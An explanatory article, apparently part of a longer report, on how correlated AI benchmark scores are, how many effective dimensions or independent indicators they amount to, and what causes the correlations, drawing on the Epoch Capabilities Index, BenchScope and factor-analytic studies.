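A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. In one of Epoch AI's examples, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes a capability gain of about 35 points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

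The formula makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts its capability at 2. It scores 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3. The latest model has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 4. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks at once, and estimates the slopes too. The number of benchmarks has grown to 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

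The index is closely related to a one-factor model. If one replaces each score by its log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score), the formula becomes a straight line:

log-odds = α_b C_m − α_b D_b.

Capability is then the factor, and the slope acts as the loading. Unlike an ordinary factor model, the index accounts for the way scores flatten near 0% and 100%, so it avoids the false second dimension in the five-model example.

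In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the index on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their 1,324 scores covered about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. R², the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

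This is a good fit for a statistical model with one number per AI system, but it is partly automatic because Ho and colleagues compared the predictions with the same scores they had used to estimate the 253 free parameters, with only about five scores per parameter. The fit shows that a single number summarises a system's scores well. It cannot show that only one dimension exists, because the formula includes only one.

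The prediction errors have a pattern, as they would if there were a second dimension. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found a second component with much the same contrast.

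Ho and colleagues also compared the index with time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. They fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where R² was 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to test, the median R² was 0.62. Six of them beat the index, but each had at most 13 models to compare. Pooling benchmarks therefore seems to give a better indicator than a typical single benchmark does, presumably because some of the benchmark-specific variance cancels out.

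The index gives too much weight to topics with many near-duplicate benchmarks, which is a problem for any dashboard. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding information. Epoch AI adds that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field. The index could therefore miss a model that is dangerous in only one way.

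The pooled score has had mixed results as a warning of faster progress. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which the pace of improvement suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months when progress sped up for all models. But in simulations without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the threshold of 2.

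### Why the number of factors differs

The table compares the studies, and its last column gives the first principal component's share of the variance. Ruan and colleagues reported theirs. The other figures are minimums, calculated by applying the formula for equal correlations to the average correlation.

| Study | Models × benchmarks | Method | Factors | Reported result | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
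| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 × 27 | Factor analysis, oblique rotation | 3 | 82% together | At least 58% |
| Ilić, 2023 (Open LLM Leaderboard) | 1,232 × 23 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 85% | At least 85% |
| Ilić, 2023 (GLUE) | 88 × 10 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 85% | At least 86% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 × 8 | Principal components | 3 | 97% together | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 × 12 | Bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% for the general factor | At least 75% |
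| Maimon and colleagues, 2025 | 60 × 44 | Principal axis factoring, varimax | 8 | Threshold of 85% together | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 × 38 | Logistic model | 1, by assumption | R² of 0.71 to 0.81 | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 × 10 | Principal axis factoring | 1 | 75% | At least 77% |
| Epoch AI, models up to 2025 | 15 or 17 benchmarks | Rank correlations | – | Median correlation of 0.73 | At least 75% |

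The studies look more alike in the last column than in their factor counts. The first component of Burnell and colleagues' data explains at least 58% of the variance. Their results seem to have no dominant dimension because the oblique rotation divided this common variance among three factors, the largest of which explains only 33%. These factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. Varimax would have hidden a dominant factor in Maimon and colleagues' data in the same way.

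Researchers' judgement can also override the formal rules. For Ilić's 1,232 models, parallel analysis indicated two factors. Ilić kept one, because the second was mainly TruthfulQA, correlated at 0.8 with the first, and raised the variance explained only from 85.4% to 87%. For the 591 models, parallel analysis indicated one factor, but Ilić and Gignac chose two because a one-factor model fitted badly. Both decisions are reasonable, but Ilić asked whether a second factor was worth keeping, while Ilić and Gignac asked whether one factor could reproduce all the correlations. Reproducing all the correlations is a much stricter requirement, particularly when a battery contains near-duplicates such as two history tests.

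The number of benchmarks also limits how many factors an analysis can find. With eight factors and twelve benchmarks, a factor model has 80 free parameters, but the data provide only 78 variances and correlations, which is too few to determine them. Eight factors require at least thirteen benchmarks, so Haznitrama and colleagues could not have found eight in their ten benchmarks even if the models had eight distinct abilities. Maimon and colleagues could find that many because they used 44 tasks, which gives a narrow ability a better chance of affecting several tasks and so forming a factor.

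## How many independent indicators do correlated benchmarks amount to?

A factor count is the number of dimensions large enough to keep, but it doesn't measure how redundant the benchmarks are. For that, statisticians calculate an effective number, which is the number of uncorrelated indicators that would match the correlated set on a stated property. The property might be the variance of an average, the spread of variance over components, or the chance of a false alarm, and the result depends heavily on the choice.

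If the forty benchmarks on the earlier dashboard share exactly one factor and every pair has a typical correlation of 0.73, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 29.47 and the other thirty-nine are 0.27 each.

### Averages, shares of variance and entropy

The simplest measure concerns the average of all the scores. The average of n uncorrelated benchmarks with variance 1 has a variance of 1/n. If K benchmarks correlate at r, their average has a variance of (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Setting the two equal gives

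n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r).

In the example, n is 40 / 29.47, or about 1.4. The average of all forty scores varies from model to model as much as the average of 1.4 uncorrelated scores would. Adding more benchmarks hardly changes this, because n cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.37 here. This is the right measure if the shared variation is error to be averaged out, but a low value is no drawback if the shared variation is the ability being measured.

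The participation ratio describes how evenly the variance is spread over the components. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_K²).

With n equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, it is exactly n. In the example it is 40² / (29.47² + 39 × 0.27²) = 1,600 / 871.3, or about 1.8. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. If q is the average squared correlation between two benchmarks, the participation ratio is therefore

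K / (1 + (K − 1)q).

This has the same form as the first measure but uses squared correlations instead of correlations. As the list of benchmarks grows, it approaches 1/q, which is 1.88 here.

The participation ratio is also useful when looking for unusual models. To find them, one might add up each model's squared distances from the average on all forty benchmarks. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this total varies, relative to its mean, as much as it would with 1.8 uncorrelated benchmarks. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, explains that how such distances behave depends on the effective number of variables, not on the actual number alone.

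The third measure uses entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by K to get its share p of the total variance. The effective rank is then

exp(−Σ p ln p).

The effective rank also equals n when n components have equal shares, but it gives small components more weight than the participation ratio does and is never smaller. In the example, the first component has a share of 0.737 and the others have 0.00675 each, so the effective rank is about 4.7. It keeps growing as the list gets longer, because each new benchmark adds another small component.

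### Counts from genetics

Geneticists use an effective number for a different reason. They may test a great many DNA variants for a link with a disease, and each test can give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) by the number of tests. This is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they often do because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Geneticists therefore multiply by a smaller, effective number of tests.

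Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, set out four formulas for how many independent tests a set of K tests amounts to. All four use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. They give K when the tests are uncorrelated (though one can fall slightly short) and 1 when the tests are perfectly correlated, but they differ in between.

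Nyholt's formula, from 2004, is 1 + (K − 1)(1 − V/K), where V is the variance of the eigenvalues. In the example V is 21.3 and the result is about 19. V/K turns out to be q, the average squared correlation again, so the formula can also be written as

1 + (K − 1)(1 − q).

Nyholt's count and the participation ratio therefore use the same information about the benchmarks, but the first is 19 and the second is 1.8, and more data would not make them agree.

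Li and Ji proposed another rule in 2005, which counts an eigenvalue of 1 or more as one test plus its fractional part and a smaller eigenvalue as its own value. The first eigenvalue, 29.47, contributes 1.47 and the other thirty-nine contribute 0.27 each, for a total of 12. Galwey's formula squares the sum of the eigenvalues' square roots and divides by the sum of the eigenvalues, which gives 16.5. Gao's method counts the components needed to explain more than 99.5% of the variance, which here is all forty.

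We can use the example to check which of these is closest. Suppose that nothing important has changed, that the benchmark readings follow a normal distribution, and that a benchmark raises an alarm when its reading is unusually high. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of a false alarm, forty independent benchmarks will raise at least one 87% of the time. With correlations of 0.73, this falls to about 28%, roughly the same as for six independent benchmarks. To reduce the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, the chance for each benchmark must be about 0.5%, as it would be with ten or eleven independent benchmarks. If the chance for each benchmark is only 0.1%, the equivalent number is about 14. Li and Ji's 12 is therefore a good approximation for the usual 5% standard, while Nyholt's 19 is too cautious. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* also found that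 Li and Ji's method agreed well with simulations.

Applied to AI benchmarks, these formulas require the correlation between the benchmarks' false alarms. In genetics, the correlation between the variants is a good guide to this. For benchmarks, the correlation between scores may be a poor guide, because two benchmarks can rank models in almost the same order and still have independent errors.

### Why the same forty benchmarks count as 1.4 or 19

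The table applies each measure to lists of 10, 40 and 160 benchmarks, with every pair correlated at 0.73.

| Measure | What it matches | 10 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K / (1 + (K − 1)r) | Variance of the average score | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Participation ratio | Concentration of variance (squared shares) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Effective rank | Concentration of variance (entropy) | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
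| Li and Ji | Number of tests to correct for | 4 | 12 | 44 |
| Galwey | Number of tests to correct for | 5.5 | 16.5 | 55 |
| Nyholt | Number of tests to correct for | 5.2 | 19 | 75 |
| Gao | Number of tests to correct for | 10 | 40 | 158 |

The measures differ mainly in how they treat the thirty-nine small eigenvalues, which together hold 26% of the variance. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the small ones contribute only 0.3% of its sum. In Li and Ji's count they contribute 10.53 of the 12. Both treatments make sense for their purpose, because the part of a score specific to one benchmark has little effect on an average of forty but gives that benchmark its own chance of crossing a threshold by accident. Quadrupling the number of benchmarks therefore adds almost nothing to the average but creates many more opportunities for false alarms.

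So the effective number of benchmarks depends on what it is used for. These forty benchmarks count as 1.4 for making an average steadier, but as 10 or more for setting alarm thresholds.

None of these measures counts factors either. Del Giudice stresses that an effective number can be larger or smaller than the number of factors, because it includes noise and depends on how unequal or correlated the factors are. Three benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 have eigenvalues of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 and a participation ratio of 2, although one factor explains all the correlations. In the invented table of mathematics, coding and law scores for models A, B and C, all three correlations were −0.5, which gives eigenvalues of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The participation ratio is again 2, but here there are two dimensions. The ratios are equal because the calculation squares the correlations, so their sign has no effect.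 In Zhu's data on twelve benchmarks, the participation ratio is only about 1.6, even though one of the usual criteria gave four factors.

Noise raises the effective number of indicators, so a higher number can reflect worse measurement rather than more varied benchmarks. If each of the forty scores picked up random error with as much variance as the score itself, the correlations would fall by half to 0.365 and the participation ratio would rise from 1.8 to 6.5.

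Adding a benchmark can lower the participation ratio. Two uncorrelated benchmarks have a ratio of 2. Adding an exact copy of one of them gives eigenvalues of 2, 1 and 0, and the ratio drops to 9/5 = 1.8. The ratio drops because the variance is less evenly spread, even though no information has been lost.

### Applying the participation ratio to 22 benchmarks

*BenchScope* measures effective dimensionality with the participation ratio, mostly within benchmarks. It starts from a table of pass/fail results with T rows for tasks and N columns for models. It subtracts each task's average pass rate to remove differences in average difficulty, then computes the participation ratio of the resulting components. The result lies between 1 and the smaller of T and N.

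Even random data would not reach that maximum, because some unrelated tasks correlate by chance when the number of models is limited. Results from random matrix theory give an approximate baseline for a table of independent entries:

TN / (T + N).

The formula for the participation ratio helps explain this. Across N models, the squared correlation between two unrelated tasks averages about 1/N, and substituting 1/N for q gives almost the same expression. Forty unrelated benchmarks tested on 60 models should therefore have a participation ratio of about 24, even though the true number of independent indicators is 40.

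The table shows 11 of the 22 results. The sizes of the data tables determine the baselines. The last column contains an approximate correction for pass/fail data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rows × models | Random baseline | Participation ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (complete) | Practical coding | 1,140 × 153 | 134.9 | 28.9 | 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 500 × 134 | 105.7 | 7.9 | 4 |
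| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 12,257 × 47 | 46.8 | 6.8 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 1,055 × 52 | 49.6 | 6.2 | 3 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 494 × 195 | 139.8 | 5.9 | 3 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 24 × 188 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 2 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 3 × 188 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Six benchmarks | 6 × 4,576 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| BFCL | Calling functions | 1,000 × 109 | 98.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
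| MATH | Mathematics | 7 × 188 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| GAIA | Agent tasks | 3 × 3,098 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |

All 22 benchmarks fall below their random baselines, with a median of 21% of the baseline, so the tasks in every benchmark overlap, as expected. Differences between benchmarks are harder to interpret. GAIA cannot score above 3 because its table has only three rows, one for each difficulty level. MuSR reaches 81% of its baseline, the highest of all, but it also has only three rows. The 22 entries are also partly repetitive. Four are versions of BigCodeBench, five are versions of SWE-bench, and six come from the Open LLM Leaderboard or its components.

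Dividing by the baseline doesn't make benchmarks of different sizes comparable either, although *BenchScope* presents it as a correction for size. It also reports results for random samples of 300 tasks and 50 models, where the baseline is 42.9. In these samples, BigCodeBench has a participation ratio of 19.7, or 46% of the baseline, compared with 21% in the full table. For SWE-bench Verified, the percentage rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. The percentages rise because the baseline shrinks much faster than the participation ratio. It is fairer to compare the participation ratios at equal size, which are 19.7 for BigCodeBench, 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for BFCL.

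*BenchScope*'s results are worth checking where possible, because some of its figures conflict and several entries in its reference list have placeholder numbers. For example, it gives the first component's share for SWE-bench Verified as 34.4% in one place and 50.5% in another. The participation ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the square of that share, which is 8.5 for 34.4% and 3.9 for 50.5%, so only 34.4% is compatible with a ratio of 7.9.

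### Why pass/fail data inflate the count

A pass/fail result records less than a score does. When two models fail a task, one may have come much closer to passing than the other, and losing this detail weakens the correlations between tasks. If two underlying abilities follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.73, and half the models pass each task, the pass/fail results correlate at only 0.52. Reducing all forty benchmarks in the example to pass or fail in this way would raise their participation ratio from 1.8 to about 3.5.

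Differences in difficulty make the problem worse. Suppose 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and both tasks measure the same ability without error. Every model that passes the hard task then also passes the easy one, yet the correlation between the two tasks is only 0.11. For a large number of error-free tasks that all measure one ability, with pass rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the participation ratio used by *BenchScope* is 2.5, and the first principal component explains only 61% of the variance. A benchmark that measures one ability can therefore appear to measure two or three.

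On the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, the six percentage scores have a participation ratio of 1.66. When *BenchScope* converted them to pass or fail, the ratio rose to 2.65 with a cut-off of 30% and to 2.96 with a cut-off of 40%.

The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that the underlying abilities are normally distributed and estimates how strongly two of them must correlate to produce the observed passes and fails. This correction roughly halves the participation ratios. It may not be enough, because *BenchScope* found that the ratio was 1.5 to 8 times too high in simulated pass/fail data with a known number of abilities. The overestimate was worst when there were few abilities. The ratio still ranked the simulated benchmarks nearly correctly, so it is more useful for comparing similar tables than for counting dimensions.

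*BenchScope* therefore calls its measure, the participation ratio, an upper bound. That is usually a sensible reading, but it doesn't always hold, because a dominant first component can keep the ratio low even when smaller real dimensions exist. For BFCL, the ratio is 1.5, while parallel analysis gives three components.

### Questions and whole benchmarks give different counts

*BenchScope* found a participation ratio of 1.1 for scores on MMLU-Pro's fourteen subjects. This matches the average correlation between subjects, which is 0.95, because fourteen scores with that correlation have a ratio of 14 / (1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1. But when *BenchScope* analysed the individual questions, the ratio was 6.8 for 47 models and 20.8 for a different set of 118.

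Averaging causes much of this gap. A single question has a lot of variance of its own, some of it luck. In a subject score, most of this cancels out. If individual questions correlate at ρ, then the averages of two separate sets of m questions correlate at

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Grouping questions by subject can lower the participation ratio even though the ability behind the answers stays the same. If 1,400 questions share one factor and correlate at only 0.1, their participation ratio is about 93 when they are tested on a very large number of models. If the same questions are grouped into fourteen subjects of 100 each, the subject scores correlate at 0.92 and their participation ratio is about 1.2.

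Grouping results into categories can also exaggerate the number of dimensions. In BFCL, which has twenty categories of function-calling tasks, the second component explains 26% of the variance in the category scores but 5% in the individual results. This is probably because an analysis of category scores gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one. *BenchScope* concludes from this case that analyses of aggregate scores exaggerate the number of dimensions, but its MMLU-Pro figures show that they can also understate it.

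For a dashboard, the relevant count is the number of independent indicators across whole benchmarks, because a dashboard normally shows one score for all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. The participation ratio of 29 describes how varied those tasks are, but not whether the BigCodeBench score adds anything to the other scores on the dashboard.

### How many of BigCodeBench's 29 dimensions are real?

BigCodeBench also best illustrates how much a large count can shrink. The correction for pass/fail data reduces its count from 29 to about 16. When *BenchScope* compared the results with shuffled data, only eight components were larger than chance would explain (a second analysis in the paper gives nine). The first was twelve times its threshold, but the eighth was only 3% above it.

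The paper then splits the models at random into two halves, fifty times, and compares the components from each half. The first component agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second moderately, at 0.69. The correlation was below 0.5 for the third and later components. Three components were enough to reproduce the full ranking of the models almost perfectly. The paper puts the number of reproducible dimensions at two or three, although the split-half test on its own supports only one or two.

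A sample of 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all use one software library had a participation ratio of about 18, nearly the same as the 19 for tasks from seven libraries. *BenchScope* takes this as evidence that a benchmark's breadth depends less on variety of topic than on variety in the logic of its tasks. But if most of each ratio comes from noise in individual pass/fail results, the two samples would have similar ratios whether or not topic mattered.

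### Counts for leaderboards and collections of benchmarks

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MuSR and the instruction-following test IFEval. Across 4,576 models, the six scores have a participation ratio of 1.66, so they amount to at most about two uncorrelated scores. BBH and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the ratio by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark. The ratio for all six benchmarks ranges from 1.49 to 2.20, depending on the group of models.

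In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) obtained 1.78 for the same leaderboard and number of models. The difference probably arises because Wang used correlations, which give every benchmark equal weight, whereas *BenchScope* centred the scores without rescaling them, so benchmarks with a wider spread had more weight. A ratio of 1.78 for six benchmarks corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.69, similar to those in studies of other benchmark collections.

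Wang also analysed twelve benchmarks on 295 models and found a ratio of 2.11, with only one component larger than in shuffled data. The result was stable: ratios from random halves of the models differed by 0.12 on average, and a sample of 50 models gave 2.07. For seven LiveBench tasks, the ratio was 2.63, but with only 37 models the 95% interval runs from 2.08 to 3.34.

One of Wang's results looks very different. For 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's data, covering coding, mathematics, images, writing and other fields, the participation ratio was 7.12. Wang attributes this to the greater variety of benchmarks. Variety may well explain some of the difference, but Wang also filled in many missing scores with averages, which weakens correlations. A ratio of 7.12 implies a typical correlation of only 0.33, while Epoch AI published a median rank correlation of 0.73. If all 31 benchmarks correlated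 at 0.73, the ratio would be 1.8. The two analyses cover different benchmarks and models, so the true figure could be well above 1.8, but 7.12 is probably too high, and Wang describes it as only indicative.

Benchmarks for robots and spatial reasoning provide a better test of variety. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) collected scores for 51 models on twelve such benchmarks and ran missing tests themselves, which left few gaps. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.49, and the first component explained 55.2% of the variance. By the formulas above, averaging the twelve benchmarks reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.9 independent ones, and their participation ratio is at most 3.3. These benchmarks are more varied than those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they still amount to far fewer than twelve independent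 indicators.

Averaging gives near-duplicate benchmarks extra weight, which can also change rankings. Two of the twelve benchmarks test pointing to a location in an image, and their scores correlate at 0.86. Another pair, on spatial relations and basic vision, correlates at 0.88. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each pair into a single score, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, *BenchScope* tried 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, and the top model changed in 38% of them. With weights close to equal, it changed in 12%.

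*BenchScope* recommends that people who maintain benchmarks check any pair with a correlation above 0.9 for redundancy, treat a collection with a participation ratio below 2 as having a single dimension, and prefer new benchmarks that correlate at less than 0.7 with every existing one. These rules of thumb all come from the same set of results, and they can be hard to satisfy. If benchmarks typically correlate at 0.73, most new ones will fail the 0.7 test, and a collection of any size will stay below a ratio of 2. A correlation above 0.9 is a good reason to merge two scores before averaging, but a weaker reason to stop running one of the benchmarks, since the second may still reveal a mistake in the first.

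## Why do scores on different benchmarks move together?

Scores on different benchmarks move together because models differ in something that helps on many benchmarks at once, such as size, general ability, the developer's wealth or familiarity with the tests. A feature that every model has to the same degree cannot cause this correlation. Several of these differences may operate together, and each would produce a positive manifold, meaning positive correlations across the benchmarks. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure a suspected cause and remove its effect, or change it and see what happens to the scores.

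### How much does model size explain?

Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so size is the obvious suspect. Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined it with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The rank correlations between subtasks ran from 0.11 to 0.93, with an average of 0.64. For each subtask, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from a model's number of parameters, n:

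score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β))).

This is the curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that it uses the logarithm of size instead of capability and has a floor c, the score from guessing (50% with two options). As before, α is the slope and β is the subtask's difficulty. Size accounted for 52% of the variance on one subtask but only 12% on another.

Kearns then subtracted these predictions from the scores and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That looks like a reduction of a quarter, but it understates the role of size, because subtracting the predictions also shrinks the variance of each subtask. If size explains a share s of the variance in every subtask, the correlation between residuals is

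(0.64 − s) / (1 − s),

which equals 0.48 when s is about 0.31. Size would then account for 0.31 of the original correlation of 0.64, or nearly half. This is a rough estimate, since the real shares vary, but it leaves about half of the correlation to be explained by something else.

Some of that remainder may still be scale, because parameter count ignores how much data a model learned from. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, used both size, s, and the number of training tokens (pieces of words), t. Each latent skill in their model has the form

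skill = a + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t).

The constant a differs between model families and reflects how efficiently a family turns resources into skill. The other coefficients are the same for all families. In a fit of three skills to twelve benchmarks, reasoning depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and data. Instruction following changed much more with instruction tuning than with size or data.

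When developers increase model size and training data together, several distinct skills can improve at once, but tuning can change one of them separately. This may be why IFEval, the instruction-following test, was the least redundant benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard. However, how the skills are labeled can depend on how many are fitted. When Polo and colleagues fitted four skills instead of three, they could no longer interpret one of them as instruction following.

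Developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the newest commercial models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. A dominant first dimension remained in both cases.

### What the structured capabilities model adds

When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the common variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Kearns argues that this factor and the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac are both proxies for model size. But a curve based on model size explains only 47% of the variance in Kearns's factor, so "proxy" seems too strong.

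Kearns's structured capabilities model is an attempt to separate size from ability. It starts from the ordinary factor model, with capabilities as the factors, and adds size as an influence on them. Capability k of model j becomes

F_kj = w_k log n_j + e_kj,

where w_k is the effect of size and e_kj is whatever else makes this model better or worse than others of its size. Size therefore affects scores only through the capabilities.

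To allow for the curved relation between capabilities and scores, Kearns replaces each score B with its log-odds, adjusted for guessing:

log((B − c) / (1 − B)),

apart from a shift and a change of scale for each subtask. With two answer options, scores of 55%, 75% and 95% become −2.2, 0 and 2.2. The final step is to estimate the loadings, the effects of size and the error variances together. With five capabilities, adding size costs only five extra parameters.

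Kearns compared versions with and without each change. In the table, RMSEA measures how badly a statistical model reproduces the correlations, so lower is better.

| Version | Largest shares of common variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| With transformed scores | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| With transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor disappears in the full model, and Kearns concludes that it was illusory. The middle row undermines this conclusion, because transforming the scores splits the factor just as well without any information about the language models' size. The three factors that replace it also still rise with size, which explains 38% to 55% of the variance in each.

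Adding size improves both the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria. The three factors are also easier to interpret than one dominant factor. The first covers simple counting and parsing, and improves even in fairly small models. The second covers logical deduction and sarcasm, and improves later. The third involves keeping track of many steps and is mostly found in the largest models.

Kearns's test on held-out subtasks gives better evidence on whether the common variance just reflects model size. Parameter count alone predicted the top fifth of scores with an average error of 3.56, far above the 1.16 for capabilities estimated from the other 18 subtasks. Performance on other tasks evidently reveals a lot about a model beyond its size. Kearns notes that the analysis is observational, so it cannot establish causation.

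### One ability, or many developed together?

If something beyond size links the scores, it might be a single ability, or developers might be improving many abilities at once to satisfy their customers. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, calls the first possibility the "deep" world, where developers can only increase the one underlying ability, and the second the "contingent" world, where improving each ability takes completely different work.

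Suppose three developers have budgets of 30, 60 and 90. In the deep world, they spend the money on general ability, and their models score 30%, 60% and 90% respectively on each of mathematics, coding and law. In the contingent world, they divide the money equally among the three subjects and get the same scores. Factor analysis cannot distinguish the two worlds because the score matrices are identical. The scores would differ only if a developer spent unevenly. If the second developer put the whole budget into coding, its mathematics and law scores would stay about the same in the deep world but fall sharply in the contingent one.

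AI systems can be narrow or general. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Real developers do spend somewhat unevenly, and Burnham found a sign of this in the benchmark data. Models score high on the second principal component if they are good at agentic tasks (multi-step work such as operating a computer) but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Burnham calls the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

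This is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Burnham acknowledges. The component is only borderline significant, and Burnham filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the resemblance within a family. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, but they might buy such data even if training on it also improved performance on other tasks.

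Burnham suggests that a better test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether it correlates with general capability. A strong correlation would favour the deep world, since nobody would have trained models for that task. But outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also probably attract more attention, so the best-known candidates would be a biased sample. A low correlation could mislead too, because a test on which nearly every model scores zero cannot correlate strongly with anything.

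### General factors without a general ability

The two rival explanations of Spearman's correlations, overlapping samples and mutual help, show how a general factor can arise without a single ability causing it.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has a large number of small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, tests then correlate because their samples overlap. The arithmetic is simple if there are N independent elements with equal variance and a test's score is the sum of the elements it uses. Suppose test i uses a random fraction p_i of them. Its variance is proportional to p_i N, and its covariance with test j is proportional to the number of elements they have in common, about p_i p_j N. The correlation is therefore

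p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √p_i × √p_j.

A single factor with loadings of √p_i and √p_j would produce exactly this pattern. If one test uses 81% of the elements and another uses 49%, their loadings are 0.9 and 0.7 and their correlation is 0.63. If every test uses 73%, every correlation is 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found for language models. A one-factor model would fit perfectly even though the elements are independent of one another.

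Language-model benchmarks probably share some elements, since nearly all of them require a model to read the question, follow instructions and give an answer in the right form. It is less clear whether this overlap is large enough to explain the correlations between scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports objections to sampling theory from the psychologists Jensen and Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should use few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while some obviously related ones correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also cause very specific impairments, although the theory suggests they should be general.

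The other theory is mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, put forward in 2006. Separate abilities help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version, each ability x_i has its own independent limit K_i and settles at

x_i = K_i + m × (sum of the other abilities),

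where m is the strength of the help. With four abilities and m = 0.2, all the correlations are 0.67, and the first principal component explains 75% of the variance. Raising the limit of one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.42. Mutualism therefore lies between Burnham's two worlds. Work on one ability does spread to the rest, but no general ability exists apart from them.

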